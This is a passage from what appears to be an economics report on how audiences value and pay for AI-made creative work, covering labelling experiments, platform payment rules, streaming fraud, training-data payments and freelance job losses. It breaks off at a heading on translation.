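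The most demanding recent test for text measured which passages people preferred, not whether they could detect AI. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading creative-writing programs, to write passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of a well-known author such as Ottessa Moshfegh. They gave AI models the same task. The writers and 131 college-educated members of the public then judged pairs of passages without knowing which were AI-written. No writer judged their own work. Three writers or five members of the public judged each pair, and the majority decided the result.

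| How the AI learned the author's style | Pairs where writers preferred AI | Pairs where the public preferred AI |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and 20 sample passages | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| Extra training on the author's complete works | 62.2% | 68.9% |

The extra training, called fine-tuning, seems to have removed the clichés and overwriting that had helped the experts recognize AI writing. The two rows aren't perfectly comparable, because the first covers 50 authors and the second only 30 of them, all living. The 56 percent is also close enough to half that it could be due to chance. The results are little evidence of whether AI can keep a whole novel coherent, but the models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do at least as well on short passages.

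Members of the public mostly praised writing that flowed and was easy to follow. One complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist famous for them. If ordinary readers want smooth prose, AI has an advantage with them that it doesn't have with critics. The writers were more upset by the results. In interviews afterward, one described feeling "pretty horrified" at having failed to recognize AI writing.

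Book buyers can judge from more than a short passage, and a few do complain about AI writing. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, collected 863 reviews of one to three stars for 78 Amazon bestsellers. In about 38 of them, or 4.4 percent, reviewers accused the book of being AI-written. Thirteen of those reviews were of books on generative AI, where such accusations appeared in 35.1 percent of critical reviews, compared with about 3 percent for all the other books. Some reviewers used "AI-generated" as an insult for bland writing, while others had evidence, such as an author who didn't exist or chatbot replies left in the text. The book with the most accusations still averaged 4.1 stars.

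### Do they like it less once they know?

To test whether people care who made a work, researchers give everyone the same work but tell some that a person made it and others that AI did. Since only the label differs, it must account for any difference in ratings beyond chance.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half of them believed Brown had written it, and the other half knew that ChatGPT had. The second group rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower. If one reader were picked at random from each group, the one who credited Brown would have given the higher score about 58 percent of the time. Some of that gap may reflect Brown's reputation, since everyone had first read a short biography of him. An AI label might lower ratings less if the alternative were an unknown writer.

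Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, tried something closer to that. Each of their 254 readers saw one of two very short AI-written stories, credited to an unfamiliar "J. Taylor", to the AI model Claude, or to nobody. On a seven-point scale, the average ratings were 4.72 for Taylor, 4.52 for Claude and 4.37 when no author was named. These differences could all be due to chance. The gap between Taylor and Claude is about half the one in the Brown experiment, but the sample is too small to rule out an effect as large as that one.

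The averages also combine readers who reacted differently. Those who felt negative about AI were less willing to recommend the story when it carried Claude's name, while those who felt positive were about equally willing either way. If a market contains both groups, an AI label might drive some customers away completely and have no effect on the rest.

The results for music are just as mixed. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* describes two studies by the psychologists Sarah Wu and Kevin Holmes, with 399 people in total. In one, they played eight instrumental pieces, half of them AI-made, and labeled each as the work of a human or an AI composer. Listeners imagined fewer and less engaging stories when a piece was labeled AI, whether or not AI had composed it. Wu and Holmes think the label makes people hear less intention in the music.

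Other listeners didn't mind the AI label. In an experiment with 425 German speakers, it did not lower ratings of electronic dance music, according to the researchers' summary in ProMarket (2026). PsyPost reports that students in Singapore responded more positively to the emotions in pop songs labeled as AI-made, though the group was small. The University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026) describes studies in which 88 percent of people said that, in the abstract, they preferred human-made music. After a minute of listening, they rated a song labeled AI as highly as the same song labeled human-made.

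Dibia cites a study in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when told that AI had made them. The effect may be larger for personal posts on social media. Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes two experiments at Copenhagen Business School with almost 700 people. An AI-generated label lowered emotional engagement by about 46 percentage points for posts meant to stir feelings, such as a travel influencer's sunset post, and by about 27 points for informative ones. The drops were about half as large when the label said that AI had only enhanced the post.

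### Do they pay less or leave sooner?

Abel and Johnson also tested whether readers would act on their lower opinion of the AI story. They stopped everyone partway through and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending. A computer then picked a price at random. Anyone who had offered at least that much paid the price and read the ending, and everyone else kept the money. Readers couldn't gain by lying about what the ending was worth to them, because their answer affected whether they bought it but not the price. The researchers used the same method to ask how many minutes of typing work people would do for the ending.

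Labeling a story as AI-made had almost no effect on what people did. The amount of money they offered differed by 0.2 cents, or about 1 percent, and the amount of work they offered differed by less than 2 percent. They spent about 2 percent less time reading the AI-labeled story. All of these differences could be due to chance.

However, the ratings and payment results conflict less than they seem to. Among all the readers, a rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer about 4.8 cents higher. If the label lowers ratings by 0.28 standard deviations, it should lower an average offer of around 18 cents by only 1.3 cents, and the experiment was probably too small to detect that. The result is good evidence that readers would not pay much more for this story if a person wrote it, but a discount of 5 or 10 percent for the AI label could have gone undetected. The readers were also halfway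 through the story and wanted to know how it ended, whereas some of them might never have started an AI story in a bookshop.

The payment experiment on music, *When Music is Made by AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026), had a different result. It tested 1,248 regular listeners of pop and electronic dance music. Those who didn't know where the songs came from slightly preferred the AI ones and would pay as much for them as for human-made songs. Telling people that AI had composed a song reduced how much they liked it and how much they would pay. The drop came mainly from pop listeners. This fits the idea that people pay partly for the performer, since pop is usually sold around a singer, while plenty of dance tracks have no vocals and a producer few fans would recognize. The two experiments differ in country, product and method, and one result on each side doesn't settle the question.

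*Made with AI* (2025) finds that people also engage less with content when it is disclosed as AI-made. The evidence comes from six experiments and from TikTok data collected after the platform introduced AI labels. Creators decide which posts to make with AI, so the TikTok data alone can't prove that the label caused the drop in engagement, but the experiments support that conclusion.

In Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI*, however, viewers of short videos engaged more when told that AI had made them, even though they thought less of the quality. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews research in which labels did not significantly change the engagement people reported. Curiosity could explain some of the higher engagement in Lau's study, and if so, the effect should fade as AI videos become ordinary.

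### What people tell surveys

Surveys show a much larger premium for human-made work than the experiments do. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. Abel and Johnson asked their readers a similar question just after the readers had made real offers, and only 36.6 percent said they would have paid more for a human-written story. Even in that group, people who thought Brown had written the story offered no more than people who knew it was AI. They had rated the AI version half a standard deviation lower, so they did seem to believe it was worse.

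The blog news247awareness (2026) gives figures by age from the Luminate survey described earlier. Among Gen Z and Gen Alpha, net interest in music they know AI helped to make fell from −6 to −16 percent during 2025, still above the −20 percent for Americans as a whole. Millennials were the most open to AI music and baby boomers the least.

In *Hollywood Is in Love With AI*, Cheng (2026) reports that many young people use AI themselves but still object to it in films. A 22-year-old told Cheng that he noticed something odd in an animated scene in the horror film *Ice Cream Man*, realized it was AI, and found it "really off-putting". He was already in the theater by then. A viewer who finds out that late can complain online or skip the director's next film, but neither affects that evening's ticket sales.

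In the Dayton studies, even listeners who liked an AI song were 15 to 25 percent less willing to endorse it, for example by sharing it. "They just don't want to be seen liking it," said Joshua Poe, one of the researchers. People could therefore listen to AI songs in private more than surveys suggest, while the songs spread more slowly by word of mouth. The researchers did not find this effect when they repeated the test with poetry.

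### Labels and filters in real use

Surveys find that most people want to know whether AI made something. In the 2025 Deezer survey, 80 percent of people wanted clear labels on fully AI-made music, and 40 percent of streaming users said they would skip such a song without listening. Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 76 percent of American adults thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell AI content from human work, but only 12 percent felt confident that they could.

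When labels exist, few people seem to interact with them. Michael Wessel, one of the Copenhagen researchers, told Sørensen that by Meta's figures, only about 0.006 percent of users engaged with its AI labels. That figure presumably leaves out people who read a label without tapping it, but Wessel also thinks Meta has made its labels easy to miss. Readers overlook labels even in an experiment. Todasco and Cesare showed each reader an author line, or none, directly before a 200-word story, and 14 percent couldn't recall the line correctly.

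Labels may reduce engagement less in practice than in the Copenhagen experiments, because people in an experiment pay attention to posts they might otherwise scroll past. More prominent labels could therefore have a larger effect. YouTube announced in May 2026 that it would move its AI labels to more visible places, and European Union rules requiring disclosure of some AI content took effect in August.

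Accurate labeling depends partly on creators disclosing their use of AI. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms apply the EU rules, notes that creators may disclose less if labels reduce engagement with their work. If only some creators disclose, viewers may mistake unlabeled AI work for human work, and the labels would then hurt honest creators most.

Filters would give better evidence than labels, because people who turn on a filter are acting on a preference. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found 17 social media platforms that offered users help with AI content, such as labels, educational material and controls over their feeds. TikTok is testing such controls, and Deezer has added a filter, but no platform seems to have published how many people use them or how their habits change. For now, the clearest test of demand for AI work under real labels is the stock-image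 site described earlier, where buyers chose AI pictures in large numbers.

### Why the maker might matter

Some of the reasons people give for preferring human work are unrelated to its quality. Among the readers who told Abel and Johnson they valued human writing more, 81 percent said it was more meaningful, 64 percent cared about writers' livelihoods, and about a third had ethical or environmental concerns about AI. Those concerns apply to every product, but most of the other reasons depend heavily on what people are buying.

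| Reason | Strong for | Weak for |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | A handmade gift, a detailed painting | A quick joke, a company logo |
| Attachment to the maker | A favorite singer or YouTuber | A stock photo |
| Shared experience | A concert, a novel friends are reading | Music to fall asleep to |
| Status | Art on the living-room wall | A song heard through headphones |
| Trust | A memoir, a guide to edible plants | A picture of a dragon |

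These placings are partly guesswork, because no experiment has compared all five reasons across products.

Effort has the most data behind it, though the data are hard to interpret. Todasco and Cesare asked readers how long the author had spent on the story. The typical guess was 148 minutes when the label named a person and 6 minutes when it named Claude. Readers who guessed a longer time also enjoyed the story more. But readers who saw the Claude label didn't enjoy it noticeably less, as they should have if perceived effort were a strong cause of enjoyment. A simpler explanation is that readers who enjoyed the story assumed it had taken longer to write, much as people assumed that their favorite pictures were human-made.

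Attachment is probably the strongest reason when it applies. *Made with AI* traces the lost engagement to a weaker sense of connection with the creator, and rules out lower perceived quality as the explanation. Customers have no such connection with a stock photographer, but fans of the science YouTuber Hank Green had a strong one. In August 2026, Green used the phrase "I appreciate the pushback", which is common in chatbot replies, and fans suspected an AI-written script. *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning* (Cobb, 2026) reports that Green denied reading from a script but admitted using AI for research, and that the backlash was swift. Those fans had come partly for Green's own judgment, so trust was at stake as well as attachment.

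Shared experience can mean feeling that someone is communicating through the work, which Wu and Holmes think an AI label takes away. It can also mean having something to talk about with other people. AI can provide that, since millions of people in China can discuss the same AI drama, but it does so less well when each listener has a different song made to order.

Buying human work can bring status only if other people know about it. Abel and Johnson's readers made their offers in private, and the researchers point out that someone might pay more for human work in public to show what they value. People who buy a painting can tell their guests who painted it, but a blogger's readers don't see which picture the blogger turned down.

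Lab-grown diamonds are a synthetic status good that people buy knowingly. They are the same material as mined diamonds, and wedding guests can't tell the two apart by eye. In surveys by the wedding company The Knot, the share of American engagement rings with a lab-grown center stone rose from about one in eight in 2019 to just over half in 2024. Producers multiplied, and De Beers, the best-known diamond miner, said in 2025 that wholesale prices for lab-grown stones had fallen by about 90 percent since 2018. Mined stones still cost many times as much, so some buyers still pay a large premium for a stone's origin, but there are fewer of them. That premium did not protect the companies that sell mined stones. De Beers' revenue roughly halved between 2022 and 2024, although weak demand in China was part of the cause.

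## How do platforms and payment rules steer consumption?

Platforms steer consumption by choosing what people see first and what creators get paid for. Listeners may prefer human singers, but they can choose only from the songs they come across. How many people play a song therefore depends on the platform's ranking as well as on taste.

### What people see

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) models how two million Netflix users choose among about 7,000 titles. Recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that they watch it. Netflix aims its recommendations at people who are likely to respond, so those users are far more likely to watch the title than an average user who doesn't see it recommended. Their existing taste for that kind of title explains about 51 percent of that gap, the recommendation's stronger effect on them explains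 42 percent, and the basic effect of showing a title to anyone explains only 7 percent.

If Netflix recommended the same popular titles to everyone, engagement would fall by an estimated 12 percent and people would watch a much narrower range of titles. Random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16 percent. Recommendations therefore seem to influence what people watch more than how much they watch. These estimates come from a model, and all the researchers worked for Netflix, but the model's predictions closely matched the results of a randomized experiment.

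Recommendation systems learn from past viewing, so they have little data on new or obscure titles and tend to suggest popular ones instead. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a 60-day experiment on 8.6 million Netflix subscribers. One group kept an old version of the system while the other received every improvement. The improvements increased total viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles, but hardly affected viewing of the most obscure ones.

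A new AI song with a dozen plays is more obscure than anything on Netflix, so improvements like these are unlikely to help it. Searches won't help much either, because the hundreds of thousands of artists Spotify has verified as human account for more than 99 percent of the artists its listeners search for.

Platforms also steer consumption through what their systems are designed to promote. The music journalist Liz Pelly told KQED that streaming services show people music they are statistically unlikely to skip, which isn't the same as music they like. A bland piano track can do well by that measure because people aren't listening closely enough to skip it.

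### What a platform gains from cheap content

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) describes a trade-off for a music service. AI songs may reduce its licensing costs in the short term, but too many of them could damage its reputation and eventually reduce its subscriptions.

A streaming service saves money by using cheaply made AI songs only if their owners accept a lower rate per play. Streaming services typically pay out a set share of their revenue, so if an AI song earns the same rate as the human song it replaces, the total payout stays the same.

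Suppose a music service has a million subscribers who pay $10 a month, and it pays out 70 percent of that, or $7 million. If it then fills a tenth of listening with music paid at half the usual rate and keeps the difference, its monthly payout falls by $350,000 and its share of revenue rises from 30 to 33.5 percent. It would lose money on the change only if more than 10 percent of its subscribers left.

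A platform funded by advertising earns more when cheap content keeps people watching longer, but less if advertisers don't want to appear beside it. If AI clips increase viewing by 5 percent and advertisers pay 10 percent less per view, revenue falls by 5.5 percent.

In both cases, the gain appears in the accounts immediately, while the damage builds slowly and is hard to trace to its cause. Outsiders can't easily check how much AI content a service carries, because a full count requires the platform's cooperation.

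### What each payment rule rewards

| Payment rule | How the creator earns | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Sale per item | A share of the price of each copy | Persuading people to buy |
| Pro-rata pool | A share of a common fund, in proportion to use | More plays or more pages |
| Advertising share | A share of the advertising sold around the work | Holding attention at low cost |
| Creator bonus | A reward for reaching a target, such as a number of views | Many attempts at a viral hit |

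Authors who are paid per sale have to persuade people to buy a book before reading it. A good cover, a popular subject and a low price help. An author who keeps 70 percent of a $3 price earns $21 from ten sales, which easily covers $3 spent on raw AI text. Bad reviews limit sales of one title, but the author can publish another.

When a platform splits advertising revenue with creators, a less popular work can earn its creator more profit. Suppose a video costs $40 to film and brings in $100 of advertising revenue, split equally. The creator makes a profit of $10. An AI video that costs $2 and brings in only $40 earns the creator $18. The platform's share falls from $50 to $20, so it would prefer the filmed video, unless the creator uses the time saved to post three such AI videos, which would earn the platform $60.

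*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models this kind of platform, adding viewers who value videos less when they are labeled as AI and a possible penalty for creators who hide their use of AI. If a label cut an AI video's advertising revenue by a quarter, its creator would make $13 by disclosing and $18 by not disclosing. If the platform caught one in ten creators who hid their use of AI, the penalty would have to exceed $50 to make disclosure worthwhile.

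Bonuses tied to views favor people who can post many clips. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) reports that, as of August 2026, TikTok's Creator Rewards Program required at least 100,000 views in the past 30 days. If one filmed clip in 1,000 goes viral, someone who posts ten a month has about a 1 percent chance of a hit that month. If an AI-made clip is only a tenth as likely to go viral, someone who posts 1,000 a month has a chance of nearly 10 percent. One AI-made story about a ginger cat whose partner leaves him for a richer cat has had 186.5 million views.

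*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) proposes paying creators in proportion to the revenue their work later brings in, which a platform can do without detecting AI. Paying in advance, based on past results, would encourage people to submit large amounts of poor work. Under the proposal, a platform wouldn't pay for AI content that nobody wants, but popular AI work would earn as much as equally popular human work.

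### Competing for one pool

Kindle Unlimited pays authors from a monthly fund according to how many pages subscribers read. An unread book earns nothing from the fund, but when subscribers read a new book, other authors receive less money even if none of them loses a reader.

Suppose the fund is $1,000 and subscribers read 100,000 pages of human-written books, so each page earns one cent. AI books then arrive, and subscribers read 10,000 pages of them.

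| | Pages of human-written books | Pay per page | Human authors' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI books | 100,000 | 1 cent | $1,000 |
| AI books replace other reading | 90,000 | 1 cent | $900 |
| AI books are all extra reading | 100,000 | 0.91 cents | $909 |

If readers bought each book separately, extra reading of AI-written books would not reduce human authors' income. When authors are paid from a shared fund, human authors lose almost as much when AI-written books add to total reading as when they replace reading of human-written books. However, Amazon sets the size of its fund each month, so it can add money to keep the pay per page steady.

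Music streaming services pay in much the same way, but by plays instead of pages, and fake plays greatly affect who gets the money. The next table uses the high end of Deezer's figures for AI music (3 percent of streams, 85 percent of them fake) and its estimate that 8 percent of all streams are fraudulent.

| Streams that count | AI tracks' share of the pool | Fake plays of other tracks | Genuine plays of other tracks |
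|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3% | 5.5% | 91.5% |
| All except fake plays of AI tracks | 0.46% | 5.6% | 93.9% |
| Only genuine plays | 0.49% | 0% | 99.5% |

Of every 10,000 streams, 300 are of AI tracks, and 255 of those are fake. If all 300 count, AI tracks take 3 percent of the royalty pool, and a musician who would otherwise earn $1,000 gets $970. If the service removes the fake streams, AI tracks account for 45 of the remaining 9,745, and the musician gets about $995.

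A shared pool attracts fraud because a fake account can take out more than it pays in. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with using bots to play AI-made songs. According to the indictment, Smith had calculated that 1,040 fake accounts, each playing 636 songs a day, would earn about $3,300 a day. That is about $95 a month per account, many times the price of a subscription. If a service instead divided each subscriber's fee among only the artists that subscriber plays, a fake account could never collect more than its own fee. When some fans also tried other work, an author or band would lose money only from those fans' fees.

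Spotify has kept the royalty pool but changed its payment rules. In late 2023, it announced charges for fraudulent streams, different treatment for recordings of noise, and no royalties for tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams, according to *New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms* (2025). Under this threshold, someone who uploads 10,000 songs and gets 100 plays of each earns nothing from a million plays. The threshold also hurts human beginners. The paper gives an example in which an artist who no longer qualifies for royalties leaves the service, and the artist's fans leave too.

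Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ 'spammy tracks'* lists other tricks that Spotify's spam filter targets, including duplicate songs with altered details and tracks just over 30 seconds long. A play earns royalties once it passes 30 seconds, so a three-minute song earns no more per play than a 31-second one, and about six of the short tracks fit into the same listening time.

### Cheaper music on popular playlists

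The best-known evidence that a platform has favored cheaper supply comes from before AI music was common. In 2017, an independent label owner told Pelly of a rumor that Spotify was filling its most popular playlists with stock music under invented artist names to reduce its royalty payments. *The Ghosts in the Machine* (Pelly, 2024), published in Harper's Magazine, reports the results of a long investigation.

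Spotify introduced its editors to "Perfect Fit Content" in 2017, according to Exclaim!'s *Spotify is filling playlists with ghost artists new report claims*. A group of production companies supplied the music, mostly for background playlists such as ambient, jazz, classical and lo-fi hip-hop. The Fader's *Spotify is populating its playlists with “ghost artists”* (2024) summarizes Pelly's finding that a few musicians recorded large amounts of it at lower royalty rates, which raised Spotify's profit margin. Spotify said in 2017 that it had never created fake artists, which is consistent with outside companies supplying them.

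The music-data company Chartmetric looked at Peaceful Retreat, a Spotify playlist with 100 artists, and could trace only five directly to real people who took credit for their tracks. Chartmetric's *Ghost Artists and the Rise of Perfect Fit Content on Streaming* attributes the others to a mixture of AI projects, pseudonyms and commissioned music.

Pelly's reporting shows that a service can replace named musicians in background playlists without many listeners noticing. It doesn't show that Spotify now does this with AI music, and the company's recent rules suggest that it doesn't. But services still have an incentive to switch wherever a supplier accepts a lower rate, and that incentive is stronger for a company like ByteDance, which owns both China's biggest micro-drama app and the video generator behind many of the app's shows.

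Ranking systems can also favor AI work without anyone intending it. In experiments published in 2024, Sunhao Dai and colleagues had language models rewrite human passages without changing the meaning, then ran searches over both versions. Search systems based on neural networks tended to rank the AI versions higher, while older systems that match keywords didn't. In 2025, Walter Laurito and colleagues found that language models choosing between products, research papers or films picked the one with an AI-written description more often than people did. Both studies tested only text, and neither measured what people went on to read or buy. These biases matter more as people let chatbots search and shop for them.

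### Bans, limits and neutral ranking

Some platforms refuse AI work. Getty Images stopped accepting AI-made pictures in 2022, and in January 2026 the music shop Bandcamp banned music made wholly or largely by AI. A platform that bans AI work gives up its share of any AI sales, so a ban makes most sense for a company whose customers pay for legal safety or to support musicians.

A milder policy is to leave the work up but stop promoting it or paying for it. In 2026, Spotify excluded from its recommendations more than 50 million tracks that it considers spam or slop (EconoTimes, *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations*, 2026). Holt (2026), in *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem*, notes that the company hasn't necessarily deleted them. Spotify says it has removed another 75 million tracks but didn't say over what period, so these totals don't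 show whether the problem is growing. YouTube announced in 2025 that it would not share advertising revenue on mass-produced, repetitive videos, though people can still post them.

Facebook treats AI slop the same as human-made content, according to its vice president of product, Jagjit Chawla, whom Li and Banks cite. If people like or share AI posts, the ranking system shows more of them. Users can press "Not interested", but studies have found that people often think such buttons don't work.

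Neutral ranking favors whoever can post the most, because each post is another chance to be noticed. It also counts likes from bots as signs of interest. Several big platforms have a reason to tolerate this, because they sell or give away tools for making AI posts. Google built its Veo 3 video generator into YouTube Shorts, but YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, also named managing AI slop as a priority for 2026. Pinterest offers filters that reduce the number of AI pictures users see, so people with different tastes can use the same site.

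### How much should a platform take from creators?

A platform that replaces human work with AI may drive away the people whose work it depends on. Katsamakas and Sanchez-Cartas, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Content Creation, and Platforms*, model a search engine that shows AI summaries of web pages. The summaries divert a share δ of the pages' revenue to the search engine. New creators enter until they only just cover their costs, which gives

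n = (1 − δ)γy/(eσ)

where n is the number of creators, γy is the value of the attention people spend on content, e is the cost of entry and σ is the elasticity of substitution between creators. If the search engine takes 30 percent of the revenue, there are 30 percent fewer creators. Those who remain raise their "price", meaning the nuisance of advertising, by 43 percent to cover their costs. Readers end up worse off.

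In this model, the search engine never drives out every creator because it also earns money from developers who build products on its data, and the first few creators' data are extremely valuable to those developers. The need to attract readers would not be enough to protect creators, since without the developers the formula would lead the search engine to take as much as it could. The model also leaves out the benefit to readers of the time a summary saves, so AI may be better for them than the model suggests.

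In *GenAI vs. Human Creators*, Ai, Simchi-Levi and Xu (2025) also find that no field of human work disappears, and that platforms buy too much work in fields that produce good training data for other fields. In their model, the AI's output in every period depends on human work made for it. But an AI that has already learned from a library of old pictures might not need new ones.

### Paying for training data can cost creators sales

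Many artists want AI companies to pay them for training data. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) shows how such payments could reduce artists' sales while raising their income.

The model has a marketplace with two creators, one better than the other, and an AI trained on both creators' work. Buyers differ in taste, so each creator's work suits some better than others, while the AI can match anyone's taste exactly. The marketplace sets one price for both creators' work and another for AI work. Creators get a share of their own sales, and they leave if their income doesn't cover the cost of staying. A creator who leaves takes their training data with them.

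The table applies the formulas to an illustration from the paper, scaled to 100 buyers with prices in dollars. Creators receive 30 percent of sales of their own work. In the last column, they also split 30 percent of AI revenue equally.

| | Before AI | AI, no pay for data | AI, pay for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's work | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of AI work | n/a | $55 | $55 |
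| Buyers of the better creator's work | 42.5 | 34.9 | 7.5 |
| Buyers of the weaker creator's work | 12.5 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Buyers of AI work | n/a | 60.2 | 92.5 |
| Better creator's income | $351 | $367 | $904 |
| Weaker creator's income | $103 | $52 | $763 |
| Marketplace's profit | $1,059 | $4,289 | $3,889 |
| Consumer surplus | $981 | $621 | $28 |

If the marketplace doesn't pay creators for their data, it has to keep the weaker creator's work cheap enough to sell, because losing that creator would ruin its AI. If it has to share AI revenue, that income is enough to keep the creator from leaving. The marketplace can then raise the price of human work and push buyers toward the AI, whose price and quality haven't changed. The weaker creator no longer sells any work, but its share of the AI revenue is nearly 15 times what it would earn without revenue sharing.

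Buyers lose almost all their surplus because the AI's price equals the most they would pay. The marketplace also earns less when it pays for data, so in this example it would pay only if the law required it. Total surplus still rises by about 5 percent because more buyers get work that suits them.

If the AI improves further, the marketplace that pays for data eventually sells only AI work. The marketplace that doesn't pay for data charges more for the AI and leaves the price and sales of human work unchanged.

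These results depend on several assumptions:

- Creators who leave can withdraw their data. Luo and colleagues note that a marketplace with permanent rights to old work has less reason to protect creators' sales.
- The marketplace's AI can't make money without the creators' data, because buyers can already use general AI tools elsewhere.
- Both creators' work has the same price. This was true of the stock-image site described earlier, but a marketplace that could set separate prices might keep the weaker creator's work cheap without cutting the better creator's price.
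- Writing prompts takes little effort. In the example, the weaker creator would start selling again only if the effort felt like a cost of more than about $36.

The model also includes only two creators, so each one's departure matters a lot. A stock-image site with hundreds of thousands of contributors would lose little if one left, so it has little reason to protect that person's sales, even if it pays nothing for data. Threatening to leave would give contributors leverage only if many acted together.

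## Do cheap AI services replace human ones?

AI has replaced some paid human work, mostly small writing and translation jobs. Much more of its use probably comes from people who would otherwise have searched the web, asked a friend or gone without help. The evidence on lost work is fairly good for freelancers, mixed for call centers, and thin for doctors, lawyers, tutors and therapists.

Customers who order an AI translation or lesson often can't judge its quality. Someone who orders a translation into Japanese usually can't read Japanese, and a patient who recovers doesn't know whether the advice helped. Economists call such services credence goods, because buyers have to take the quality on trust even after using them. Clients can also hold a human provider responsible. A doctor can lose a license over bad advice, while someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice usually bears the consequences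 alone.

A cheap AI service can replace a human one, attract people who never bought the human one, or act as a complement, increasing demand for human help. All three can happen in one market. Suppose 100 tenants in a town each pay the same lawyer $200 a year to check a lease. Then 1,000 tenants start using a free AI service. Twenty of them would otherwise have paid the lawyer. The other 980 would have signed without advice, but 30 of them now learn that they have a serious problem and hire the lawyer, who ends up with 110 clients. The AI service could still have had 1,000 users if all 100 original clients had left the lawyer, so we can't tell from the number of users whether the lawyer gained or lost clients.

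### How much people use AI for services

Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified a sample of messages from OpenAI's consumer plans. By July 2025, about 700 million weekly users were sending around 18 billion messages a week. The figures in the last column are the shares multiplied by that total, and they are rough because the shares cover the preceding year.

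| Kind of help | Share of messages | Messages a week |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring and teaching | 10.2% | 1.8 billion |
| Health, fitness, beauty and self-care | 5.7% | 1 billion |
| Translation | 4.5% | 800 million |
| Computer programming | 4.2% | 800 million |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | 300 million |
| Games and role-play | 0.4% | 70 million |

Most of these requests are probably too small to have been paid work. Few people would hire a translator for a menu or a tutor for one algebra problem.

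### What happened to freelancers

Websites such as Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com match clients with people who work remotely on short contracts. A completed job on Freelancer.com paid $335 on average, according to *Making Talk Cheap* (2025). AI can do many of these jobs for a few dollars or less.

One study of these markets, summarized in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), found that posts for writing and coding jobs that AI can automate fell 21 percent compared with posts for more manual jobs, and that generative AI reduced posts for image work by 17 percent. Not every post leads to paid work, though. Freelancer.com's clients posted 1.1 million jobs in fiscal 2024 and paid a little over $130 million. At $335 per completed job, that is about 390,000 jobs, or roughly a third of those posted.

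*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) instead uses payment data from the expense-management company Ramp. Among firms that were buying from freelance marketplaces in early 2022, those marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66 percent in late 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025. More than half of the firms had stopped using them. Some of that drop would have happened without AI, because every firm in the sample started as a customer, so the data include firms that left but not firms that joined later.

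To isolate AI's effect, Stevens compared firms that had relied heavily on freelancers with firms that had used them little. The heavy users cut freelance spending more and increased AI spending more, adding 3 cents of AI spending for each dollar cut. (The study's main estimates, a 15-point cut and a 0.8-point increase, imply about 5 cents.) Moderately heavy users added 30 cents. These figures leave out the time employees spend using the AI, so none is the full price of replacing a freelancer. Stevens also acknowledges that freelance spending by the heaviest users may have started falling before ChatGPT appeared.

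*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at OpenAI and Upwork, compares 63 categories of work to test whether freelancers lost the kinds of work that people do with ChatGPT. The results fit replacement in 43 categories, where either people used ChatGPT heavily and the category's share of Upwork posts fell, or they used it lightly and the share rose. Posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall, while video and animation posts grew by about a third relative to the rest of the site.

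The other 20 categories don't fit the replacement pattern. In six, people used ChatGPT heavily and freelancers still gained share. Both companies have a commercial interest in showing that AI and freelancers can coexist, but the method doesn't seem to exaggerate or hide replacement in an obvious way, and if anything it understates it. Both measures divide by a category's share of posts in early 2023, so a category that happened to be busy then would appear to have low ChatGPT use and would tend to lose share afterward, the opposite of what we'd expect if ChatGPT were replacing freelancers.

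Small jobs seem to be disappearing fastest. Edgeman (2026), in *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, reports that Fiverr's active buyers fell 25.8 percent in a year, to 2.4 million, while spending per buyer rose 12.9 percent, to $373. These figures imply that total spending fell about 16 percent, from $1.07 billion to $900 million. Average spending could have risen without anyone spending more if the buyers who left had been ordering $20 logos. Fiverr attributes the loss of buyers partly to a decline in cheap, simple jobs and partly to changes in web search, which also hurt the stock-image companies.

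Some freelance work has grown because of AI. Upwork (2026) reported that clients spent $112 million on freelancers with AI skills in the third quarter, 55 percent more than a year earlier and about 12 percent of all spending on the site. Chin and colleagues found that fixed-price budgets for AI-related jobs were about 52 percent higher than for other jobs in the same category and month. But they count any job that requires an AI tool as AI-related, so some of this growth may be in existing kinds of work that now require AI tools.

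*From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research finding that, in the occupations most exposed to AI, top-rated freelancers lost as much work and income as other freelancers, and perhaps more. But in machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for beginners.

Freelancers who use AI themselves may not benefit from the time they save. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) is based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, most of whom used generative AI and expected it to shrink their market. Clients who use the same tools know how quickly the work can be done and expect to pay less for it, so a designer who finishes in two hours instead of eight gets paid for two.

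### Translation

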